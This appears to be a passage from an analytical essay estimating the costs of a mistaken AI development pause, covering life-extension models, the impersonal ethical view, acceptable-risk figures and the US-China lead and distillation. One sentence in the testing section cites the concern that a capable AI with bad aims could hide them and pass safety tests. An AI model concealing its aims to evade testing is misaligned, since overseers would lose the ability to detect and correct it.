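Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful AI would supposedly remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. Their answers show that sick old people value the months they have, but are weaker evidence about whether a healthy 70-year-old would value another 1,300 years as much as a child values the first 70.

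### Would medicine improve anyway?

Bostrom also posted the paper on a discussion forum, where he answered some of his critics. One critic objected that the paper models AI safety in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the chance of greatly extending lives without superintelligence. Suppose researchers were certain to find, without superintelligence, a treatment in 30 years that gave everyone 1,400 years of life. In the model, about 47% of people alive today would survive to receive it, so average life expectancy without AI would be about 680 years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk of launching now would fall from 97% to 51%. If the treatment had only a one-in-four chance of arriving, the limit would be about 86%.

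A medical discovery made without frontier AI 30 years from now would hardly change the cost of a one-year mistaken pause, because it would come too late for someone who dies next year. Such discoveries reduce the cost of a mistaken pause only if they arrive during the pause or very soon after it would have ended. A discovery 30 years from now would, however, limit the damage from a pause that lasted decades.

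Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He notes that such progress has been slow but hopes AI short of superintelligence could speed it up. This is one of his reasons for thinking any pause should come as late as possible, when medical researchers would have better AI tools. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and starts with a 50% risk. The best pause at the end of those five years lasts 1.3 years with today's death rate, but 6.1 years if other medicine has by then cut the death rate to the level he expects after AI.

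Critics also asked about cryonics, or freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it works, people frozen during a pause would lose some time rather than the rest of their lives. Bostrom thinks there is "a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, so cryonics would reduce the harm of a mistaken pause for very few people.

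### When treatments reach only some people

The model assumes that the death rate falls for everyone on launch day. Bostrom expects trials and delivery to delay new treatments from AI just short of superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence would avoid these delays, although doctors and factories would have to deliver its treatments too.

In the original model, the loss would fall from 33.6 to 26 years per person if the treatments took ten years to reach people and a pause still delayed them by a full year. With the actual death rate, the loss would barely change, because about as many people will die in the tenth year as in the first. Slow delivery makes the loss much smaller only if something other than AI, such as the drug trials discussed earlier, determines how soon the treatments arrive.

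Unequal access matters more. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the treatment. Humanity's average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and no reasonable person would risk a catastrophe for that. If the treatments reached half of humanity, the loss from a false alarm would be half as large. Bostrom says that longevity medicine developed without superintelligence would struggle to make a global difference if it was expensive. Successful AI might make such treatments cheap, but his average of 1,400 years holds only if it does.

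### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out that the simplest model would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40.

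Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. That model leaves out how the extra years are shared out and their falling value, so he adds more complicated ones. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to distinguish between killing a random selection of people and allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are identical. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance also still produces extremely unequal results.

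The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem with a smaller percentage. If the risk today is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the basic timing model recommends launching after nearly nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Many people would find it horrible to kill 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and a 32% chance that everybody dies is arguably worse, because it could leave no survivors to rebuild.

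This is a good objection to using average life expectancy to decide how much danger to accept. It is a weaker objection to our estimate of the harm from a false alarm, in which a launch kills nobody, but that estimate relies on the same averaging. The loss averages ten years per person, but in the model a small minority lose nearly everything. Somebody who rejects the averages because they hide the deaths of 97% of humanity should also be wary of an average that hides 62 million deaths in a single year.

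### Caring about more than our own lives

Most of the argument in the forum was about the person-affecting premise, that only the lives of existing people matter. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer before any modelling. If the premise is true and only AI can make those lives very long, he argued, then of course existing people should gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a small chance of immortality.

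Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position. He said he was studying it separately as one part of a more complicated ethics, as his earlier papers had done with the impersonal view. He also argued that governments come closer to caring only about their present citizens than to caring equally about everybody who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

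The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the narrower criticism that a model counting only years of life and their quality leaves out other things people want. Even those who care only about people now alive may want their children to be happy, the world to continue after them, and a society they can understand. Bostrom agreed that such wishes exist and said that concern for children would favour a longer wait, while concern for parents would favour a shorter one.

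Another reader used Bostrom's basic model to calculate how much longer people could wait if they gave up some life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in the model is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait about 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

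So a small amount of concern for the future makes the recommended pause about sixteen times longer, which also increases the loss from a false alarm. If there was never any danger, the average person in the same model loses about 330 years of life by waiting 11 years, roughly three times what the generous people in the example expected to lose. They expected a smaller loss because they believed there was a 20% chance that launching immediately would kill them.

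### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's later models come closer to what he thinks would be sensible. He divides the time before superintelligence is fully deployed into a period before anyone can build it and a period after someone can. In the first period, he assumes safety research removes 5% or 10% of the danger each year. In the second, when researchers can test the real system, he assumes a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and 25% a year for one more year, after which progress slows again.

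At these rates, a pause of 0.3 years (3.6 months) after the system exists removes about 30% of the danger, while a pause of the same length at an earlier stage removes about 3% at most. If the alarm is false, both pauses lead to the same number of deaths, so a late pause removes much more danger for the same possible loss of life.

If superintelligence is five years away and research removes 10% of the danger each year until then, the best pause at the end in Bostrom's model is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 20% and 1.3 years for a risk of 50%. His assumed bursts of fast progress end at these same times, so the recommended lengths mostly follow from his assumptions. No one has measured how quickly safety research would advance with a real superintelligence to study. If it were also possible to speed up the earlier period, the model's best strategy would be to build the system as soon as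 possible and then, for the same 20% risk, pause for 1.3 years.

Testing would shorten unnecessary pauses. In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If superintelligence is available immediately and nobody can run tests, the best fixed pause in one scenario is 3.9 years. With tests, people wait an average of 1.4 years if the true risk started at 1% and 7.3 years if it started at 80%. At about ten years of life per person for each year of delay, testing would save roughly 25 years per person in the 1% case. But the model assumes that test results are accurate. If Kokotajlo is right that a capable AI with bad aims could hide them, a dangerous system would pass as easily as a harmless one, and the early launches would be the deadliest.

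Bostrom summarises the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and then be ready to slow down briefly before using it fully. He offers this only as a possible reading of the results and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

One harm of false alarms that he lists is missing from all our estimates. If a pause comes too early and people decide that it was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Suppose that a mistaken pause lowered the chance of a useful later one by 10 percentage points, and that the later pause would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 points. The mistake would then add half a point to the risk. For people who could have lived for 1,400 years, that is an average loss of 7 years, compared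 with the 10 they lose to deaths during the year's delay.

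## The cost when future people count

If a safe AI would have extended lives to 1,400 years, a mistaken one-year pause takes about ten years of life from the average living person. That estimate ignores everyone not yet born. The impersonal view counts them too, and on that view the loss from a year's delay is enormous. Yet people who hold this view usually accept a delay more readily than people who count only the living, because counting future people makes the loss from extinction even larger.

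### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses if it settles space later than it could. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so the people that energy could have supported during the delay never exist.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" begins with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and holds about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. With lives of about a century, every second of delay in colonizing it would forgo more than ten trillion lives. A larger estimate assumes simulated minds instead of biological people. One star's energy could power 10⁴² calculations a second and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. The loss then rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

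Even at the lower rate, a pause that postponed settlement by a year would forgo about 10²¹ lives, compared with the roughly 62 million people who die each year. Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save an expected 1% of a billion years, which is why Bostrom says it would justify a delay of "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

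The number of people per star cancels out of this threshold, as the 1,400-year lifespan did in the last section. Anyone who cites ten trillion lives a second as a reason not to pause has to apply the same figure to extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never settling space, not the loss from delay.

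The argument requires that distant welfare counts nearly as much as present welfare. Bostrom says some discounting wouldn't change his conclusion, but an ordinary economic discount rate would. At 3% a year, a one-year delay loses about 3% of the future's value, as in our earlier estimates, rather than a billionth.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also covers people who care only about those already alive. If none of those alive will live to see space settled, extinction would shorten their lives by an average of 40 years. Bostrom ranks that with poverty, hunger and disease as a very important concern, but not one that outweighs everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to some living people surviving to enjoy a settled galaxy. If the benefit to them would be large enough, living people have strong reasons both to avoid a catastrophe and to hurry, since they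 have to survive until then. His 2026 model, which we used in the last section, quantifies that tradeoff.

### When a delay lengthens history

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a delay uses up some of a limited stock of time. The philosopher Toby Ord examines that assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve of how much value humanity achieves in each year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. A delay moves the curve to the right. How much value is lost depends on whether the end of the curve moves too.

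Suppose that humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out. A one-year delay adds a year at today's level of value and removes a year at the final level. The loss is

(*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*,

where *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*ₑ is the value of a year at the end and *d* is the length of the delay. If a year at the end is worth 1,000 times as much as a year now, a one-year delay costs 999 of our present years.

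If humanity ends because of something it invents, and a delay postpones that invention by a year as well, the delay adds a year at today's level and removes nothing. This is a gain even if AI itself was never dangerous. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord makes this argument without the mathematics. Speeding up progress has the opposite effect, which he compares to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because you reach the best music sooner but hear one song fewer.

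Ord's examples of fixed endings include asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Endings whose timing depends on progress include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a civilisation that declines under its own bureaucracy. He doesn't say which kind is more likely and insists that he isn't arguing against progress. His formulas assume that everything speeds up or slows down together. A pause on frontier AI would leave nuclear weapons and gene synthesis on their old schedule, so neither case fits exactly.

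Neither formula depends on how long the future lasts, whereas the loss from extinction grows with the length of the future. Ord calculates that if humanity would last a million years, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. The loss from delay is smaller still if the world catches up after a pause. It is then only the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between a year's value when the world catches up and a year's value now. Bostrom's ten trillion lives a second are therefore relevant only if a pause in the 2020s still delays the settlement of space centuries later. In Gan's model, a laboratory that restarts after a year's halt recovers more than half of the delay within another year.

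### Dangers that continue during the pause

Other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, would continue during a pause. If a safe AI would have removed most of these threats, a mistaken pause leaves people exposed to them for longer. On the impersonal view, this longer exposure is much worse than the loss of starlight that goes unused during the pause.

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century. It puts the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, which leaves about one in fifteen for other causes, or roughly 0.07% a year. These are personal judgements, but they give an order of magnitude. If the yearly risk is 0.1% and AI would have ended it, a one-year delay loses 0.1% of the entire future in expectation, or a million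 years out of a billion.

The claim about ten million years therefore holds only if nothing else can destroy humanity in the meantime. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about one in a million. At that rate, a one-percentage-point fall in the risk from AI would justify a delay of at most ten thousand years, but if the yearly risk were 0.1%, it would justify a delay of about ten years.

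The same reasoning shows when a pause for a real danger should end. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching AI against the risk from everything else. If safety research removes a tenth of the danger each year and the other risks are 0.1% a year, waiting makes sense until the danger from AI has fallen to about 1%. At that point, another year of research would remove 0.1% of risk, and the wait would add the same amount.

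*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, so delaying it could increase the risk from synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology. A delay is then good overall only if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, which it isn't in a false alarm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches a similar result for technology in general, because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. The exceptions are extreme policy failures and cases where speed itself creates danger.

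Both arguments are strongest in the safe-takeoff case. In the no-takeoff case, a slightly better model might help someone design a virus without helping anyone stop it, so a pause might reduce other risks even if the worry about loss of control was mistaken.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will ever fall very low. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, reducing this risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a short "time of perils", with fewer than 50 centuries of high risk followed by a risk below 1% per century. He finds three arguments for this unconvincing. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity can expect to last only about a thousand more years. A one-year delay still loses about 0.1% of the future, provided later years are much better than this one, but that is one year rather than a million.

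### One year's delay as a risk of extinction

We can compare the two views by the risk of catastrophe that someone holding each would accept to avoid a one-year delay. Someone who would accept a 0.1% risk would support a one-year pause only if it lowered the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Who or what counts | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Living people, everyone equally likely to die each year | 2.4% |
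| Living people, actual death rate | 0.7% |
| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1% |
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost of delay | 0.002% |
| Everyone, in a future of a million years | 0.0001% |
| Everyone, in a future of a billion years | 0.0000001% |

The two middle estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. He gave them in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a blog post arguing that people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI mostly want the same future.

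The gap between 2.4% and 0.7% comes from the error in Bostrom's death rate that we corrected in the last section, while the gap between 0.7% and 0.002% comes from a difference in values. The 0.7% figure is based on treating a catastrophe as equal in badness to the deaths of everyone now alive. Greenblatt's number is about 350 times smaller, which implies that he considers a catastrophe about 350 times worse. That is a strong preference for the future, but far weaker than Bostrom's 2003 numbers would imply. Jones's planner, who counts later generations but discounts their welfare, accepts a risk of between about 0.1% and 0.7% for faster growth alone.

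Greenblatt's overall estimate is 50 times higher than his estimate for deaths because it includes what might go wrong during the wait. He assumes that the American government is already acting strongly against the danger, and puts the chance of a shock that leaves AI in worse hands at about 1% a year. If such a shock raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points to the expected risk. Part of this added risk disappears if the alarm is false, because careless officials can't lose control of an AI that was never going to escape, although they could still use it to oppress people.

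Another commenter, Logan Riggs, argues that a year's delay has to lower the risk by 1% to be worthwhile, because about 1% of people die each year. He adds that someone who cared mostly about their young children would accept 0.1%, or even 0.02%, since children rarely die. Michael Dickens replies that the 1% rule works only for people who don't care at all about people not yet born.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, questions how much would be lost in an AI takeover. He argues that if future beings count, AI systems with complex goals of their own may count too, and a takeover might replace one set of descendants with another instead of ending the future. This raises the acceptable risk substantially only for somebody who thinks the AI's future would be nearly as good as ours. A future nine-tenths as good would reduce the loss from a takeover by nine-tenths and so raise the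 acceptable risk tenfold, while one a tenth as good would reduce the loss by only a tenth.

### Holding both views at once

Most people care about future generations to some extent, but less than about their families. Suppose that somebody considers the loss of all future generations *k* times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. The highest risk they should accept to avoid a one-year delay is then roughly

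0.7% / (1 + *k*),

ignoring the tiny cost of the delay to future people and the other dangers. If they care equally about both losses, *k* is 1 and the answer is 0.35%. If *k* is 10, it is about 0.06%. Even a modest concern for the future therefore makes a mistaken pause look much cheaper than it does on the person-affecting view.

The decision is harder for somebody who is unsure which view is right. One method is to multiply the stakes on each view by the probability that it is correct. Ten billion people around every star in the supercluster for a billion years would amount to about 10³⁰ lives. Somebody who gave the impersonal view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right would still have to count 10¹⁸ lives, over 100 million times today's population. Under this method, almost any doubt about the person-affecting view has the same effect as rejecting it.

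Many people take that as a reason to reject the method. Bostrom and Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, so that the delegates bargain and no theory wins just because it assigns larger values. The forum reader who gave up a tenth of his life expectancy to let humanity wait 11 years made a similar compromise. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says only that whether mixed views lead to the same conclusion as the impersonal view depends on what else they include.

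### What the public seems to think

Surveys conflict on whether people value present lives more than future ones. In the early 1990s the economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save lives later. The typical respondent treated one life saved today as worth more than 40 saved a century from now. But Ord cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, who found that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit to others arrives. Much of the difference comes from how researchers word the question.

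People's judgments about extinction also depend on how the question is worded. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% to everyone was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. About three-quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. None of these surveys measured how much risk people would accept to get a technology a year sooner.

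Barnett looks at how people behave instead. Societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up government debt and have fewer children, so he thinks the common-sense answer is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Greenblatt replies that people also do little to extend their own old age and care much more about children dying than old people dying. He halves the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, to get roughly 0.1%.

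Habryka thinks even that is far too high. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guesses that society would tolerate about 0.01%. Greenblatt agrees that governments wouldn't knowingly accept a 0.1% risk for that reason, but points out that they have lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades. He suspects that people would judge speeding AI up by a year and adding 0.1% risk very differently from refusing to delay it by a year to remove 0.1% risk, although both choices involve the same tradeoff.

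## Ground lost to rival states

Most of the calculations so far treat the world as if one planner decided for everybody. In practice the United States might pause while China carried on, and opponents of a pause often say that China would then take the lead. Amodei accepts this as a limit on his own proposal. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. The objection depends on four claims:

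1. One country halts frontier development alone.
2. Its rival keeps advancing at its old speed.
3. The halt therefore uses up the lead month for month.
4. Losing the lead is costly.

If all four are true, a mistaken pause gives up the lead without any benefit. But a rival that learns from the leader may also slow down during the pause, and the harm from losing the lead depends heavily on whether a takeoff is coming.

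### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Most other estimates are close to this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, puts the lag at about eight months. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models that anyone can download matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI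 Competition* cites a joint American and British assessment that put Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Kimi K3 closed the gap on one measure within hours of its launch, when it took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, which ranks models by how users judge their work. But Chinese developers appear to have copied most from American models in coding, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, so a coding ranking probably understates the overall gap.

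Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. A company on that schedule that is four months behind on release day will be nearly ten months behind the day before its next release, and seven months behind on average, even though its underlying pace hasn't changed.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 at 145.3, with a likely range of 141.9 to 148.4. The American frontier rose by about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so that range covers nearly eight months of progress. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but a headline about a single new model can easily be wrong by several months.

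Release dates may understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the gap.

These figures also measure something slightly different from what matters for a pause. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published numbers are backward-looking, but how long a country can safely pause depends on the forward-looking gap, which in turn depends on how fast the follower would move once the leader stopped.

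### What the follower gets from the leader

A December 2026 ChinaTalk article on how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI borrows the term "drafting" from cycling. A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep pace with far less effort. The best-known kind of drafting in AI is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also adopt methods that the leader has already proved, buy the same type of training data more cheaply a few months later, pick up ideas from other researchers, or steal a model.

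Distillation works well because it lets the follower skip a compute-intensive step. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a Chinese developer can train on the solutions that American models find this way. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

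According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated the effect of distillation by starting from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting in all its forms is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

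The evidence behind the 6.5-month figure is thin. ChinaTalk itself calls such evidence useful but scarce, and IFP's policy report takes its similar figure of seven months from "a US industry estimate". American AI companies want governments to act against distillation, so they have a reason to emphasise it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as rather benign, such as using another company's model to clean up existing data, and judges that the campaigns Anthropic reported had a very mixed effect.

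In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Z.ai, a leading Chinese laboratory, then fell behind schedule with its next large model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a source who said the new safeguards were partly responsible. This supports the idea that Chinese progress depends on American models. But on 19 November the United States also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, so it will be unclear which measure caused any later delays.

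### A 12-month halt with and without drafting

We can use the IFP figures to work through a year-long American halt. All leads are in months of normal American progress.

China starts 6.5 months behind. If it keeps its old speed, as the objection assumes, it gains a month every month, catches up about halfway through the year, and ends the year 5.5 months ahead.

Suppose China's speed depends on drafting. With only its own computing power, China would start 13 months behind. Its chips keep accumulating during the halt, so this gap shrinks by a month each month. Drafting covers half of whatever gap remains, as it covers half of the 13 months today. The last column shows the case where China had never drafted.

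| Months into the halt | American lead if China keeps its old speed | American lead if drafting halves the distance | American lead if China had never drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 9 | China ahead by 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | China ahead by 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If learning from American models doubles China's speed, China would slow to half its old speed during a pause, because those models would stop improving. The United States could then halt for 13 months before China drew level, twice as long as the objection implies. A two-year halt would leave China ahead by 17.5 months if it kept its old speed, or by 11 months of progress at the slower speed.

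The right column depends on how much past copying would still help a Chinese laboratory. If the laboratory can use a distilled model to write code and run experiments, past copying gives it a lasting head start and it will slow down little. If each new advance needs large training runs that it can't afford, it will slow down a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that distillation alone probably can't produce strong reasoning, and that laboratories still have to do much of the reinforcement learning themselves. That suggests progress would slow substantially, though probably by less than half.

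The American lead might also recover after the halt. If data-centre construction continued, American companies would still have many times China's computing power when the halt ended, and in Gan's model a laboratory makes up part of the delay once it resumes work. American companies could also build on Chinese advances, since most Chinese developers have published their best models for anyone to download.

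How quickly China catches up also affects the other costs of a false alarm. If China passes the frozen American models after 6.5 months, the world's best AI starts improving again, and its benefits arrive 6.5 months late instead of 12. If China only catches up at the end of the pause, the benefits arrive a full year late. An estimate that adds a full year of lost growth and medicine to a full loss of the lead therefore counts some of the losses twice, as long as people elsewhere could use the Chinese models.

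### Less computing power or later releases

A government could slow its companies without stopping them. ChinaTalk compares limiting the resources laboratories may use, such as computing power, with requiring longer safety tests before they release finished models.

Each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so giving up a large share of it loses less ground than it seems to. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each of its four doublings contributes equally, one doubling is worth 3.25 months.

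| Computing power that American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Nine tenths | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

These are the leads the two countries would settle into over time if the past relationship between computing power and progress continues. They are consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

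Release delays could even widen the real American lead. Suppose American companies hold every new model for an extra six months, and drafting still takes Chinese developers halfway to the newest model they can reach, which is now six months old. China, which would be 13 months behind without drafting, would end up 9.5 months behind the best American models instead of 6.5. Customers would see a much closer contest, however, because the American products on sale would be only 3.5 months ahead of the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's rough calculation instead treats drafting as worth a fixed six months. On that assumption, holding models for six months would deprive Chinese developers of six months of fresh models, and the balance may hardly change.

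If the alarm proved false, release delays would protect the lead but make customers wait the full six months for models that already exist. Limits on computing power would give up some of the lead, but customers could use the chips freed from training. Neither policy protects against theft. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A successful theft would erase the lead at once, with or without a pause.

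### How a rival could speed up

Chinese developers may need less computing power than these calculations assume. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, with about a tenth of the computing power behind OpenAI's o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in written testimony that efficiency is a much more central part of research in China than in the United States, "largely out of necessity".

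Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can close the gap. Testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, so richer laboratories can test more of them, and good ideas spread in both directions. He expects distillation to shrink a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but not to remove it. But his argument depends on American laboratories running experiments, and during a strict year-long halt only Chinese researchers would be doing so.

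China would gain more from additional chips than from better ideas, but it will struggle to get those chips quickly. In Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from chips rented remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing both would cut its supply by almost 45%. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would put China nearly three months further behind, before accounting for drafting. Individual companies could be set back much more. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power.

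Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. The memory-chip maker CXMT has started making the memory that AI processors need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The AI Futures Project thinks China could mass-produce its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to matter much to a one-year halt in 2027, but they could decide the outcome of a halt that lasted into the 2030s.

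Beijing could move faster by putting the chips it already has into one project. The United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, but they are split among many companies. The AI Futures Project imagines China pooling 10% of the world's chips in a national programme while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. At the rate we used above, an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times amounts to a lead of only two or three months, so a short American halt could lose the lead even after accounting for drafting. A halt would also give Beijing a good reason to pool its chips, since it would offer the first real chance to get ahead.

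A halt might also push Chinese companies to stop copying. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a LatePost paraphrase cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation can at best keep closing the gap and makes it hard to overtake. If American models stopped improving, every Chinese laboratory would face that problem. Some would probably stall, but others might learn to advance the frontier themselves.

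China could therefore advance faster or slower than expected during an American pause. Because it builds on American advances, there is good reason to expect it to slow down during a short pause. That slowdown may not last through a long one, since China could pool its chips and rely on its own research.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lead could matter enormously. It describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that time to strengthen their cyber defences and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government builds them into its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, uses them for surveillance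 and hacking, and sells cheaper AI to much of the world.

Anthropic argues that a state with the best model could deploy a new military capability within weeks, and that AI would speed up research on chips, medicine and materials, so a lead in AI would produce leads in those fields too. As an example of a head start, it cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Selected partners got early access in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, its government could have used the same bugs to break into computers.

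Anthropic wrote these scenarios to persuade policymakers, and it would profit from the rules it recommends. The scenarios also compare strong export controls with weak ones, not a pause with no pause. If the United States had secured a 24-month lead, it could halt for a year and still be a year ahead. If it had done nothing, a halt of the same length could use up its entire lead.

Furman, the Harvard economist who doubts that a pause would cause a recession, thinks much less depends on being first. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?*, he argues that nobody can win because there is no finish line. He compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver needs the extra speed, but for most people the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour is irrelevant. He thinks the best model matters for cyber operations, espionage and military uses, where a country has to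 be better than its rival, and for the share prices of the companies that make it. The effect on the wider economy, in his view, depends much more on how people use AI in their jobs.

Anthropic and Furman agree on more than it seems. Anthropic also says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and Furman accepts that second best may not be good enough for national security. They disagree mainly about whether a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The answer depends on the kind of false alarm.

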